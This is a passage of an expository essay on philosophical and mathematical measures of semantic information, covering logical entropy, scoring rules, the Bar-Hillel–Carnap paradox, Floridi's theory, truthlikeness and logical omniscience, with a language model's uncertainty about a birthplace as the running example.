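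In general it is the sum of p(1 − p), which equals one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Ellerman (2021), in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and Its Relationship to Shannon Entropy*, calls this quantity logical entropy and interprets it as the probability that two independent draws differ. If the model answered the question twice, choosing cities at random according to its credences, it would name two different cities 64 percent of the time.

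The formula is much older than the name. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini published it in 1912, and Alan Turing used the sum of squares, which he called the repeat rate, to break codes at Bletchley Park in the Second World War. Edward Simpson, who also worked there, proposed the same sum in 1948 as a measure of how far a few species dominate a population. According to a colleague whom Ellerman quotes, Simpson did not credit Turing because he feared breaching security.

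Ellerman calls the measure logical because it counts the pairs of possibilities that a question separates. Four cities make 16 ordered pairs, counting each city paired with itself. "Which city?" separates 12 of them and "which country?" separates 6, so if the cities have equal weights, the logical entropies are 0.75 and 0.375. A redundant claim separates no new pairs, so it adds no logical entropy.

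Counting pairs also solves a problem with Shannon entropy, in which the overlap between two questions does not correspond to any set of possibilities. With the model's credences, "Kyiv or not?" has a logical entropy of 0.5, "Ukraine or not?" has 0.18, and the two together have 0.58. The overlap is 0.10, which is the probability that one draw is Kyiv and the other Warsaw, the only pair that both questions separate. *What can (partition) logic contribute to information theory?* describes a transformation that turns the formulas for logical entropy into Shannon's. In the basic formula, it replaces 1 − p with log₂(1/p), that is, it replaces cont with inf.

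A drawback of logical entropy is that it does not add up for independent questions. Two independent questions with even odds have a logical entropy of 0.5 each and 0.75 together, whereas Shannon entropy gives 1 + 1 = 2 bits. Shannon's rule for splitting a choice into two steps also has to change. The question about the country contributes 0.18, and the choice of city within Ukraine has a logical entropy of 0.57, but its weight is 0.81 instead of 0.9 because the choice of city matters only if both draws land in Ukraine. *Coding-Logic Correspondence* (2025) notes that logical entropy is usually not the limit on what a code can achieve, so it has no counterpart to the average number of yes-or-no questions in a guessing game.

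When some credences are unknown, maximizing Shannon entropy and maximizing logical entropy can also give different values for them. If we know only that the credence in "Kyiv or Odesa" is 0.8 and the credence in "Kyiv or Lviv" is 0.6, maximizing Shannon entropy gives Kyiv 0.48, as before, but maximizing logical entropy gives it 0.45. Ellerman shows that maximizing logical entropy picks the credences closest to equal in Euclidean distance, among those consistent with the known ones.

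Expected cont can also fall when evidence leaves the model just as uncertain as before. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define the cont of a claim relative to some evidence as the weight that the claim excludes beyond what the evidence already excludes. The average then equals the sum of p(1 − p), computed with the updated probabilities, multiplied by the probability of the evidence. Suppose the model learns that the musician is left-handed, which it had thought 50 percent likely whatever her birthplace. Its credences in the four cities stay the same, but the expected cont falls from 0.64 to 0.32 because there is less weight left to exclude. Anyone measuring uncertainty should leave out the extra factor and recompute logical entropy from the updated credences. Expected inf does not have this problem and stays at 1.69 bits.

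### The same numbers as penalties for forecasts

Both averages also appear in the scoring of forecasts. A scoring rule compares a forecaster's probabilities with what happened. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the alternative that turned out true. This is the inf of the true alternative, computed from the forecaster's credences, so the penalty that a model should expect, given its credences, is their Shannon entropy.

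The other common rule comes from Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, who proposed it in 1950. It adds up the squared gaps between each credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for the alternative that happened and 0 for the rest. If the musician was born in Kyiv, the model's penalty is

(1 − 0.5)² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36.

The penalty is 0.76 if she was born in Odesa and 1.16 if she was born in Lviv or Warsaw. In general, the penalty when an alternative with credence p is true is 1 − 2p + S, where S is the sum of the squared credences. The average of p, weighted by the model's credences, is also S, so the expected penalty is 1 − 2S + S = 1 − S. This is the logical entropy, which is 0.64 in the example.

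The Brier penalty matches cont only on average. A rule that used cont as the penalty, 1 minus the credence in the true answer, would have the same average for an honest forecaster but would reward exaggeration. The model could lower its expected penalty from 0.64 to 0.5 by claiming to be certain of Kyiv. Under the Brier rule, the same claim would raise the expected penalty to 1, because the penalty would be 0 half the time and 2 the other half. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty would be infinite half the time. Statisticians call a rule proper when honesty gives the lowest expected penalty, and the logarithmic and Brier rules are both proper.

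These expected penalties come from the model's own probabilities, so they don't measure its accuracy. A model that is certain the musician comes from Warsaw has zero entropy on both measures, no matter how often similar musicians come from Kyiv.

### Choosing the weights

Measuring a claim's content independently of the probabilities any model assigns still requires logical probabilities. Carnap and Bar-Hillel found a serious fault in the seemingly natural choice of giving every possibility equal weight. Suppose a census taker finds that the first two inhabitants are male. Of the 64 possibilities, 16 remain, and the third inhabitant is male in 8 of those. The probability that the third is male is still one half, as it would be after a thousand men in a larger census. They wrote that with these weights "experience cannot teach us anything about the future", and recommended using them only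 where past observations matter little.

Their alternative gives equal weight to each statistical description, which states how many inhabitants there are of each kind but not who they are. The census has 20 of these, so each gets 1/20, and the possibilities that fit a description share its weight equally. Only one possibility fits "three young men", so it gets 1/20. Six possibilities fit "a young man, an old man and a young woman", so each gets 1/120. This gives uniform communities more weight, so learning that two inhabitants are male now raises the probability that the third is male to 2/3, and the inf of "the third inhabitant is male" falls from 1 bit to 0.58. In a language with only one property, the inf of "the next person has it" is 0.13 bits if all ten people observed so far have it, and 3.58 bits if none of them do.

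This fixes the fault, but logic does not single out these weights either. Carnap argued that they were in a certain sense the simplest ones that allow learning. Later philosophers proposed families of weights, which *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (Saz and Fekri, 2026) reviews. In the version by Jaakko Hintikka and Risto Hilpinen, one parameter sets how fast an agent comes to accept general laws, and another sets how fast it learns to predict the next case. Saz and Fekri use equal weights by default and call this a modelling choice rather than a logical necessity. That is a fair description, and it means that two people can agree on all the logic and still disagree about how much content a claim has.

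The weights also depend on the language, so adding cities to it can reverse which of two claims has more content without changing what either claim means. With four cities, "Poland" excludes three and has a cont of 0.75, while "Kyiv or Odesa" excludes two and has a cont of 0.5. If the language also includes Kraków and Gdańsk, "Poland" excludes three of six cities and its cont falls to 0.5, while "Kyiv or Odesa" excludes four and its cont rises to 0.67.

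Such reversals never occur between two claims when one entails the other. "Kyiv" excludes everything that "Ukraine" excludes, and more, in any language that can express both and with any positive weights. Only comparisons between claims like "Poland" and "Kyiv or Odesa", neither of which entails the other, depend on the language. These are the comparisons that Popper had thought arbitrary. In a note added later, he repeated that any scale for all statements must contain an arbitrary element from outside logic. His example was "all adult men are less than nine feet high", whose content depends on how one chooses to measure height.

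Carnap and Bar-Hillel treat the dependence on language partly as something to study. They call a language efficient when its basic descriptions have high expected information compared with other languages for the same subject. Their example is a New Yorker who describes the weather as warm above 75 °F, cold below 40 °F and temperate in between. If he moved to San Francisco, he would say "temperate" almost every day, and boundaries at 50 and 60 °F would be more informative. They add that treating a property and its negation alike makes a language as efficient as possible before there is any evidence, which they think makes the equal treatment less arbitrary. This argument is weak, because equal probabilities always maximize expected information, whether or not they fit the world.

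The languages in the 1952 report are also limited to a finite number of properties. They have no measurable quantities such as length, and no relations, so they cannot express "the pedestrian is left of the car". Hintikka later extended the theory to first-order logic, which has relations and words such as "some" and "all".

Saz and Fekri use this extension to decide which observations to send to self-driving cars. Cars in their simulated city stop, slow down or drive on according to rules with conditions such as "there is a pedestrian in the intersection". Each car sees only its surroundings, but an assistant can send it a few observations of things farther away. The system selects the observations that minimize the expected remaining cont, summed over all the rules' conditions. In the best case, cars that received no observations chose the same action as a fully informed car in 86.9 percent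 of time steps. One selected observation raised this to 98.4 percent, and three raised it to 100 percent. Five observations picked at random raised it to only 95.2 percent. The gains were smaller when the assistant had to rely on what other cars had seen instead of on roadside sensors.

The results show that the selection works, but are weaker evidence for the measure behind it. Several conditions can be true together, so the sum counts shared uncertainty more than once, as a sum of yes-or-no entropies does. Equal weights cause a bigger problem. The language distinguishes about 17 billion patterns of relations between two individuals, and nearly all of its possible worlds contain almost every kind of thing. So any condition the selected observations have not confirmed gets a probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds the remaining uncertainty to zero for every selection.

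Saz and Fekri therefore replace the formula with a ranking that gives the same order. They rank first the observations that leave the fewest conditions unconfirmed, and use finer criteria only to break ties. A programmer could write that first step without logical probabilities. The experiments compare the system only with random selection, so they do not show how much the content measure contributes.

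## Why a contradiction comes out as the most informative claim

By Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures, a claim has more content the more possibilities it excludes. "Kyiv, and not in Ukraine" excludes all four cities, so its cont is 1, the maximum. Its inf is minus the log of its logical probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The contradiction's probability is 0, so its inf is infinite. A developer who ranked a model's answers by content would put this contradiction first.

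In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), Luciano Floridi named this result the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox, "with a little hyperbole". In his example, "a triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon".

Floridi notes that the paradox also appears if one defines a claim's content as the set of sentences it entails, instead of the possibilities it excludes. A contradiction entails every claim, so any measure that never ranks a claim below something it entails must give the contradiction the highest value, whatever its formula. If the contradiction scored zero on such a measure, no claim could score more than zero.

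Shannon entropy avoids the paradox because its list of alternatives contains only things that can happen. Adding a contradiction to the list would not change the entropy, because an alternative with probability p contributes p × (−log₂ p) bits, which approaches zero as p does. At a probability of 0.001, the contribution is about 0.01 bits.

### "Too informative to be true"

Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that a self-contradictory sentence comes out as the most informative, writing that it "asserts too much" and "is too informative to be true." They admitted that this might seem strange, since no ideal receiver would accept such a sentence. But information in their sense does not imply truth, and a false sentence with a lot of content is highly informative.

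This makes sense if content measures how much a speaker asserts. Suppose a speaker says "Ukraine", then adds "Kyiv or Warsaw", which leaves only Kyiv, and then adds "not Kyiv", which leaves nothing. The total cont rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and then to 1. A contradiction results when a speaker has already described the situation completely and continues to exclude possibilities.

Giving this reply means accepting that content is not the amount a listener learns. It also means that a speaker cannot aim only to maximize content, because the sentence with the most content is a contradiction, which nobody should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unlikely that many readers are satisfied with the reply.

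Floridi lists three ways other researchers had dealt with the problem. Some gave every contradiction the same infinite value, as an economist might put an infinite price on something impossible. Some decision theorists left contradictions out from the start. Others gave them the value zero.

### Floridi's distance from the truth

Floridi wanted a theory that explains why a contradiction carries zero information. He thinks contradictions come out as the most informative claims because the classical theory treats truth as irrelevant. In his theory, information has to be true, so "false information" is not information, just as a false policeman is not a policeman.

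He measures how informative a claim is by its distance, Θ, from the actual situation. The complete and exact truth has a Θ of 0. Other true claims have positive values, which rise towards 1 as the claims become vaguer, and a tautology has exactly 1. False claims have negative values, and a contradiction has −1.

His worked example has three individuals and two properties. The individuals could be three figures, each of which may or may not be four-sided and may or may not be right-angled. As in the census, there are 64 possibilities, and a complete description joins six basic claims with "and". Suppose all three figures are in fact four-sided and right-angled.

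For a false claim, Floridi counts the wrong parts:

Θ = −(number of wrong basic claims ÷ number of basic claims).

A complete description with one mistake therefore has a Θ of −1/6.

Counting mistakes does not work for claims that are true but vague. "The first figure is four-sided or the second one is" contains no mistake, yet it leaves a lot open. For these claims Floridi counts the possibilities that remain:

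Θ = number of possibilities in which the claim is true ÷ 64.

He gets a series of such claims by joining the six basic claims with "or" and then changing one "or" after another to "and". The weakest claim, that at least one of the six is true, leaves 63 possibilities. The next ones leave 31, 15, 7 and 3. (His text has 35 in place of 31, but his own formula gives 31.)

The informativeness of a claim is then 1 − Θ²:

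| Claim | Θ | 1 − Θ² |
|---|---|---|
| Complete truth | 0 | 1 |
| True, leaves 3 possibilities | 0.05 | 0.998 |
| True, leaves 31 possibilities | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| True, leaves 63 possibilities | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Tautology | 1 | 0 |
| False, 1 of 6 wrong | −0.17 | 0.97 |
| False, 3 of 6 wrong | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| False, 6 of 6 wrong | −1 | 0 |
| Contradiction | −1 | 0 |

The tautology and the contradiction both get zero because 1² and (−1)² are both 1. According to Floridi, a tautology excludes no possibility and a contradiction is not a possibility, so no one can learn from either which situation is actual.

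Floridi wanted the first steps away from the truth to lower a claim's informativeness more than later ones, as a first lie damages trust more than a fifth. His formula does the reverse because it squares Θ. The first mistake in a complete description lowers the score by 0.03, and the sixth lowers it by 0.31. He does get the pattern he wanted from a second measure, the quantity of information. For true claims, he calculates it from the area under the curve of 1 − Θ². The claim that leaves 31 possibilities has an informativeness of 0.77 but a quantity of only 0.33.

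### Where the zero comes from

Coghill (2025) argues in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* that the paradox survives in Floridi's theory. The contradiction "the first figure is four-sided and not four-sided" has two parts, one of which is wrong, so the formula for false claims gives it a Θ of −0.5 and an informativeness of 0.75. Floridi's conditions reserve a Θ of −1 for contradictions, but the formula can never give −1 to a contradiction of this kind, because such a contradiction always contains a true part. The formula does give −1 to a consistent description that is wrong on all six points.

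Floridi assigns −1 to contradictions directly instead of using the formula, as Cevolani (2011) explains in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information*. Cevolani adds that the 0 for the complete truth is also stipulated, since counting possibilities would give 1/64. Floridi could use the direct assignment to answer the objection, but then his theory explains why contradictions score zero no better than the researchers who had simply given them that value.

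Coghill's replacement measures vagueness and falsity on two separate axes. It assigns zero informativeness to tautologies and contradictions, but it gives every claim the same value as its negation. If the musician was born in Kyiv, "not Kyiv" is as informative as "Kyiv". Coghill defends this with the riddle of two guards, one of whom always lies and one of whom never does. A visitor who knows which guard is the liar can learn the right door from either. But the visitor can learn from the lie only because they know it is a lie. A person who trusted "not Kyiv" would end up further from the truth, so the measure removes the strange result for contradictions but introduces another for false claims like this one.

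Floridi's formulas also cover too few claims. D'Alfonso (2011), in *On Quantifying Semantic Information*, counts 14 types of claim in the worked example, while 64 possibilities allow 2⁶⁴ propositions. It is unclear how many errors a false claim contains if it includes "or".

The measure can also give the same proposition different scores when one basic claim entails another. Suppose again that the musician was born in Kyiv. "Odesa" is a single, wrong basic claim, so its Θ is −1 and its informativeness is 0. "In Ukraine, in Odesa" has one mistake in two parts, so its informativeness is 0.75. But the two are the same proposition, since Odesa is in Ukraine. Floridi's example avoids this problem because its basic claims are logically independent, but a model's answers about places and dates usually aren't.

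### Does information have to be true?

Several philosophers reject Floridi's starting point, that information must be true. Scarantino and Piccinini argue in *Information Without Truth* that the main notions of information in cognitive science and computer science allow a system to have information that something is so when it is not.

Lundgren argues that when two witnesses contradict each other, a jury has two pieces of information and must decide which is true. On Floridi's view, the jury could not say which testimony was information until it had settled the case. Likewise, a weather forecast would become information only the next day, if it proved true. Lundgren also doubts the comparison between false information and a false policeman, because a false alarm is still an alarm.

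Lundgren also raises a more formal objection, using the sentence "This is not semantic information." The sentence is meaningful and well formed, so if information is defined as meaningful, well-formed and true, the sentence is information exactly when it is true. But it is true exactly when it is not information, so calling it either true or false leads to a contradiction. Lundgren does not think this defeats Floridi outright, but a theory that leaves truth out of the definition avoids the problem.

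Lundgren resolves the paradox by separating being information from being informative. A contradiction can be information, in the sense of meaningful content, without informing anyone. Floridi considered a similar solution, that cont and his own measure measure different things. He rejected it because Carnap and Bar-Hillel had presented cont as the amount of information a sentence carries, and he could see no uncontroversial sense in which a contradiction carries more than a truth. But there is such a sense, because a contradiction entails more. Lundgren is right that the paradox disappears once "informative" no longer means "has a lot of content". However, he leaves open how to measure informativeness, and suggests that Floridi's formula might work.

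That formula fits Lundgren's view better than Floridi's. It scores a description with one mistake at 0.97, higher than a true claim that leaves 31 possibilities open. Bório de Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, concludes that the requirement that information be true comes from outside the formula. His example is the ideal gas model, which is false of every real gas but which physicists use to make good predictions. Floridi's measure can score how close the model comes to the truth, but his theory doesn't count the model as information.

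Fresco and Michael (2016), in *Information and Veridicality*, also blame a confusion of information with informativeness, and they identify two other assumptions that can make the result look paradoxical: that logic is a theory of how to draw inferences, and that an inference is rational whenever it is valid. They reject all three. The last two matter because every sentence follows validly from a contradiction. Someone who reads "Kyiv, and not in Ukraine" could validly infer that the musician was born in Warsaw, but a sensible reader would assume that the writer had made a mistake and look for it. This convincingly explains why the result seems so odd and leaves cont unchanged, but it doesn't give a number for how much the reader learned.

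### Logics that tolerate contradictions

Another response is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. In many of these logics, a claim can be true, false, or both.

Gorsky (2018), in *The Dissolution of Bar-Hillel–Carnap Paradox by Semantic Information Theory*, works this out for a paraconsistent logic called LFI1. With k basic claims there are 3ᵏ possible descriptions instead of 2ᵏ. If the basic claims are "it is hot", "it is rainy" and "it is windy", 9 of the 27 descriptions make "hot" both true and false. "Hot and not hot" therefore has probability 9/27, and its inf is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A full description has 4.75 bits. Gorsky concludes that the paradox vanishes because the information in a contradiction is finite and computable.

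The simple contradiction no longer ranks highest, but a larger one takes its place. A sentence that contradicts itself about heat, rain and wind is true in only one of the 27 descriptions, so it has 4.75 bits, as much as any full description. LFI1 can also express that a claim is consistent. The sentence "It is hot and not hot, and its being hot is a consistent matter" is true in none of the 27 descriptions, so its inf is still infinite.

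A better reason to want a logic like this is that one contradiction should not determine the score of a whole set of claims. D'Alfonso imagines a database of 100 true claims to which someone adds the negation of one of them. The database now contradicts itself, so its cont is 1, no matter how many of the other claims are false. Giving it zero, as Floridi does, is no better, because the other 99 claims are still true. A long answer from a language model can easily contain one such contradiction. D'Alfonso uses a paraconsistent logic called LP and counts a claim that is both true and false as half a mistake. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, his method gives 0.67 to "hot, rainy, windy and not hot", 0.5 to "hot and not hot", and 0.33 to "not hot, not rainy, not windy and hot".

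Someone can agree with Floridi that information must be true without ruling out contradictions. Allo (2010), in *A classical prejudice?*, points out that some philosophers believe that some contradictions are true, and for them a contradiction can meet the requirement. To exclude contradictory information, Floridi would have to add that information cannot also be false.

### Truthlikeness

Philosophers of science were studying closeness to the truth long before Floridi. Popper believed that science makes progress even though most of its theories turn out to be false, so he needed a sense in which one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. He called this closeness verisimilitude, and many later writers call it truthlikeness. In 1963 he defined one theory as closer to the truth than another if it entails every truth the other entails, adds no falsehoods, and either entails more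 truths or avoids some of the other's falsehoods.

In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another theory. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast is "hot, rainy and not windy" and another is "hot, not rainy and not windy". The first has one mistake and the second has two, so the first should be closer to the truth. It entails "rainy", which is true and does not follow from the second forecast. But it also entails "rainy and not windy", which is false and does not follow from the second forecast either. Whenever a false theory entails an extra truth, joining that truth to one of the theory's falsehoods gives an extra falsehood.

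Similarly, avoiding a falsehood means losing a truth. The second forecast entails the falsehood "not rainy", which the first avoids. But the second also entails the truth "windy or not rainy", which the first does not. Each forecast therefore entails truths and falsehoods that the other does not, so Popper's definition cannot rank them.

Later theories instead measure how far a claim is from the truth. The distance between two possibilities is the share of basic claims on which they differ, so if the truth is "hot, rainy and windy", then "hot, rainy and not windy" is 1/3 away. When a claim leaves several possibilities open, Tichý and Graham Oddie average their distances from the truth. "Hot" leaves four, at distances of 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which average 1/3. Truthlikeness is 1 minus the average distance, so "hot" gets 0.67. "Hot and rainy" gets 0.83, and a forecast that is wrong on all three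 points gets 0.

Cevolani credits Martin Frické with first proposing, in 1997, to use such measures for information. For Frické, a true statement is more informative the more specific it is, and a false one can still be informative about the parts of reality it approximately describes. D'Alfonso takes up this approach and tests the average measure in detail.

He finds two faults in it. The first is that a tautology gets 0.5 although it carries no information, because it leaves all eight kinds of weather open, at an average distance of 1/2. The second is that a vaguer truth can score higher than a more specific one. "Windy, or hot and not rainy" gets 0.60, but "hot or windy", which follows from it, gets 0.61. The vaguer claim allows one more possibility, hot and rainy without wind, which is close enough to the truth to raise the score. Of the 2,187 ways to choose two truths about this weather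 such that the first entails the second, 366 give the second a higher score.

Other measures correct this. Ilkka Niiniluoto, a Finnish philosopher, studied several that combine the distance of the closest possibility with that of the farthest one, or with a sum over all of them. Under these measures, a true claim never scores below another true claim that it entails. Cevolani prefers the partial truth measure, which uses only the farthest possibility. It gives tautologies zero and never ranks a consistent claim below anything that the claim entails. Its scores can be harsh, though. "Not windy" gets zero because the farthest possibility it allows is wrong about everything, while "hot, rainy and not windy" gets 0.67.

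None of these measures gives a value to a contradiction, because a contradiction leaves no possibilities whose distance one could measure. Taking the average would mean dividing by zero. Cevolani suggests stipulating a value of zero, as Floridi did. He also concludes that truth and information are best analysed as separate concepts, which one can then use to build truthlikeness. That supports Carnap and Bar-Hillel, who kept truth out of their measure of content.

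### The caterer's guests

The Stanford Encyclopedia's caterer, who will have exactly 200 guests and is better served by the false claim "201 guests" than by the true claim "between 100 and 200 guests", is a good test of all these measures. Suppose the venue holds 400 people, every number from 0 to 400 has equal weight, and distance is the error in guests divided by 200:

| Claim | cont | Floridi's 1 − Θ² | Average truthlikeness |
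|---|---|---|---|
| 200 guests | 0.998 | 1 | 1 |
| 201 guests | 0.998 | 0 | 0.995 |
| 400 guests | 0.998 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 100 and 200 guests | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Between 0 and 400 guests | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 200 and exactly 201 guests | 1 | 0 | undefined |

Of the three measures, only truthlikeness ranks "201 guests" just below the truth and above the vague claim. Cont gives all exact numbers the same score. Floridi's formula treats "201 guests" as one wrong basic claim, so it scores no better than "400 guests". This goes against his own intention, because he introduced distance with the example of a library with nine people in it, where "there are ten people" is a much smaller error than "there are fifty".

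Truthlikeness does not follow entailment among false claims, and here that seems right. "201 guests" entails "more than 200 guests", which scores only 0.50 because it allows anything up to 400. A caterer who plans for 201 has no reason to plan for "more than 200". Floridi makes the general point that someone who prefers a near miss to a vague truth need not prefer everything that follows from the near miss.

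Two claims can be equally close to the truth and still differ in usefulness. If 200 guests are coming to dinner, "199 guests" and "201 guests" are both off by one, but a host who cooks for 199 will be one meal short.

### Miller's objection about language

Miller also objected that the distance-based measures' rankings depend on the choice of basic claims. We can add two new words to the earlier example of hot, rainy and windy weather. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. A language with the words "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" can express everything the original language can.

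| Description in the first language | Mistakes | The same description in the second language | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The two false descriptions have changed places, though neither has changed its meaning. Logic does not favour either language. A speaker of the first could call "Minnesotan" artificial because it is defined in terms of "rainy", but a speaker of the second could define "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or neither" and find that just as artificial.

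A defender of truthlikeness therefore needs some other reason to prefer one set of basic claims. Sometimes the purpose provides one, as when a caterer pays for each meal and the right distance is the difference in the number of guests. The musician's birthplace has no such obvious measure. If she was born in Lviv, "Warsaw" is nearer than "Kyiv" on the map, but "Kyiv" is in the right country. A developer who scores a model's wrong answers by their closeness to the truth has to decide which kind of closeness matters, and two reasonable developers could rank the same answers differently.

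### Measures that need to know the answer

All these distances are measured from the actual situation, so whoever calculates them must already know it. Floridi accepts this and writes that his theory presupposes "localised omniscience" about the system in question. Someone with an answer key can use his measure, or truthlikeness, to grade a model's answers afterwards and give partial credit for a near miss.

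The model answers without access to the truth. If two models both answer "Kyiv", one with a credence of 0.5 and the other with 0.99, they get the same score, whatever the truth is. Floridi allows that someone who does not know the truth can estimate Θ by probabilistic reasoning. But a model would need credences in the four cities to make that estimate, so it would already need a measure of its own uncertainty.

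## Uncertainty about what follows from what

Another surprising result of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures is that logical truths and truths of arithmetic such as "17 × 19 = 323" get zero, the lowest value. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept the same result for the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet at one point, given the axioms of Euclidean geometry.

This makes proofs seem pointless. In a valid argument, the conclusion excludes only possibilities that the premises already exclude, so it adds nothing to their content. Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction, echoing C. D. Broad, who had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, quote Michael Dummett's version of the complaint, that anyone who accepted the axioms of a theory would already know all its theorems, and mathematicians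 would only have to write them down.

A common reply, which Carl Hempel gave in 1945, is that a theorem adds nothing to the axioms but can still be psychologically new to someone. Carnap and Bar-Hillel similarly suggest thinking of a sentence's information as what it would carry for an "ideal" receiver, who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics and every consequence of any other facts they have. They compare this receiver to the ideal gases of physics, which are useful to study although no real gas is ideal. They also allow for a psychological amount of information, which might be high for some people in the case of "17 × 19 = 323", but they do not say how to measure it. Measuring a real reasoner's uncertainty requires some measure of this kind of information.

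### Coherence leaves no room for doubt about mathematics

Suppose a concert promoter has a credence of 0.5 that exactly 323 people bought tickets. Someone asks whether the audience would exactly fill 17 equal rows. The promoter knows that about one number in 17 is divisible by 17, doesn't do the arithmetic, and answers 0.06. This is a sensible estimate, but "323 tickets" entails "a multiple of 17", so the two credences are incoherent.

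*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme case, the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true in every possibility, so every other claim entails it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, a coherent reasoner must give it a credence of 0. In neither case can a coherent reasoner give the natural answer, about 10 percent.

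Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what they know. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* explains that standard models of probability build in this assumption, because they always give equivalent claims the same probability.

The betting argument for coherence makes the same assumption. A bookmaker could sell the promoter a ticket on "323" for 50 cents and buy one on "a multiple of 17" for 6 cents, for a guaranteed gain of at least 44 cents. But only a bookmaker who had done the multiplication would know to offer these bets. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, conclude that avoiding every such loss would require logical omniscience.

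In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement, that a reasoner's credences must respect an entailment only once the reasoner has proved it. The promoter does not violate this requirement, but it does not explain why 0.06 was a better answer than 0.9.

### Hintikka's apparent possibilities

Hintikka's solution was to count possibilities as they appear to someone who has not finished reasoning. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, Hintikka explains that some of the possibilities a sentence seems to involve are merely apparent, and that only logical inference can rule them out. Surface information is measured with these possibilities included, so deduction can increase it by ruling them out. Depth information, which excludes them, is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's content extended to languages with relations, so deduction never increases it.

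For example, take two claims about an orchestra: "one member admires every member" and "there is a member whom nobody admires". Each can be true or false, which gives four combinations. But the claims cannot both be true, because the member who admires everyone would have to admire the member whom nobody admires. Someone could miss this contradiction because the claims are about different people.

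Suppose each pattern starts with a weight of 0.25. "If one member admires everyone, then nobody goes unadmired" excludes only the pattern in which one member admires everyone and someone goes unadmired, so before the inference it has a surface cont of 0.25 and a surface inf of 0.42 bits. After the inference, both values are zero. The 0.42 bits measure what a person learns by seeing that the two claims conflict.

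The excluded pattern's probability must move to the three remaining patterns, but logic does not determine how much each one gets. If all of it goes to the other pattern in which one member admires everyone, the probability that such a member exists stays at 0.5. If the three patterns share it equally, that probability falls to one third.

Hintikka's method uses constituents, which describe the world completely up to a certain depth. The depth is roughly the number of individuals considered together in a description. A constituent lists the kinds of individuals that exist, including how they relate to others, and states that there are no other kinds. Increasing the depth splits each constituent into more detailed ones. A mechanical check removes those that are obviously contradictory. Some inconsistent constituents pass the check and are exposed only at a greater depth, where every more detailed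 version of them fails it.

Surface information at a given depth spreads the weight over all the constituents that have passed the check so far, so a computer can calculate it. Every inconsistent constituent fails at some depth, but no program can compute in general how deep the check must go to find them all, because such a program could decide whether any given sentence of first-order logic is provable, which is impossible. Depth information is therefore not computable, and Hintikka considered measures that nobody can calculate "well-nigh absurd".

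A reasoner can also assign credences to constituents. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) proves that equivalent sentences can then receive different credences. Its proof uses two inconsistent constituents, which are equivalent because neither can be true. A reasoner who has not yet found the inconsistencies can still give them different credences. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (2020) builds on this by modelling what the reasoner knows, and the credences it derives also do not assume logical omniscience.

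The main objection to Hintikka's measure is that it covers too few inferences. Surface information grows only when a reasoner has to bring in new individuals and consider how they are related. D'Agostino and Floridi point out that the measure does not apply to arguments that use only one-place properties, such as "young", or only connectives, such as "or". For sentences built from connectives alone, surface and depth information are equal, so every valid inference counts as uninformative. That leaves out Carnap and Bar-Hillel's whole census, as well as the birthplace example. Two equivalent sentences of this kind also have the same surface information, even if it takes hours to see that they are equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hintikka's attempt "technically heroic if ultimately unsuccessful".

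### Grading inferences by temporary assumptions

D'Agostino and Floridi address the inferences that Hintikka's measure leaves out. Anyone can check an argument that uses only connectives by listing every combination of true and false for its basic claims, but n claims have 2ⁿ combinations. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that checking such arguments in general is as hard as a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. D'Agostino and Floridi argue that if checking the conclusion can be this hard, it is misleading to say that the premises already contain it.

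They grade an inference by its use of what they call virtual information, which the reasoner doesn't have but assumes temporarily. From "Kyiv or Odesa" and "not Kyiv", a reasoner can infer "Odesa" directly. Inferring "Ukraine" from "Kyiv or Odesa", "if Kyiv, then Ukraine" and "if Odesa, then Ukraine" takes more. The reasoner has to suppose first that the city is Kyiv and then that it is not, and see that "Ukraine" follows either way. Neither supposition is in the premises, so both are virtual information. The first inference has depth 0 and the second has depth 1.

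Higher depths require assumptions within assumptions. Consider the claim "she was born in Kyiv, studied in Vienna or plays the cello", and the seven other claims that result from negating one or more of its parts. Each of the eight claims rules out one of the eight possible combinations, so they cannot all be true. Supposing that she was born in Kyiv is not enough to show the contradiction, because four of the claims still have two undecided parts. If we also suppose that she studied in Vienna, one claim implies that she plays the cello and another implies that she doesn't. The other cases work the same way, so the contradiction has depth 2.

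A long proof can have less depth than a short one. One of D'Agostino and Floridi's examples takes eleven steps to get from seven premises to its conclusion, but it has depth 0 because it makes no assumptions. Even "Kyiv or not Kyiv" has depth 1, because a proof with no premises has to start from an assumption.

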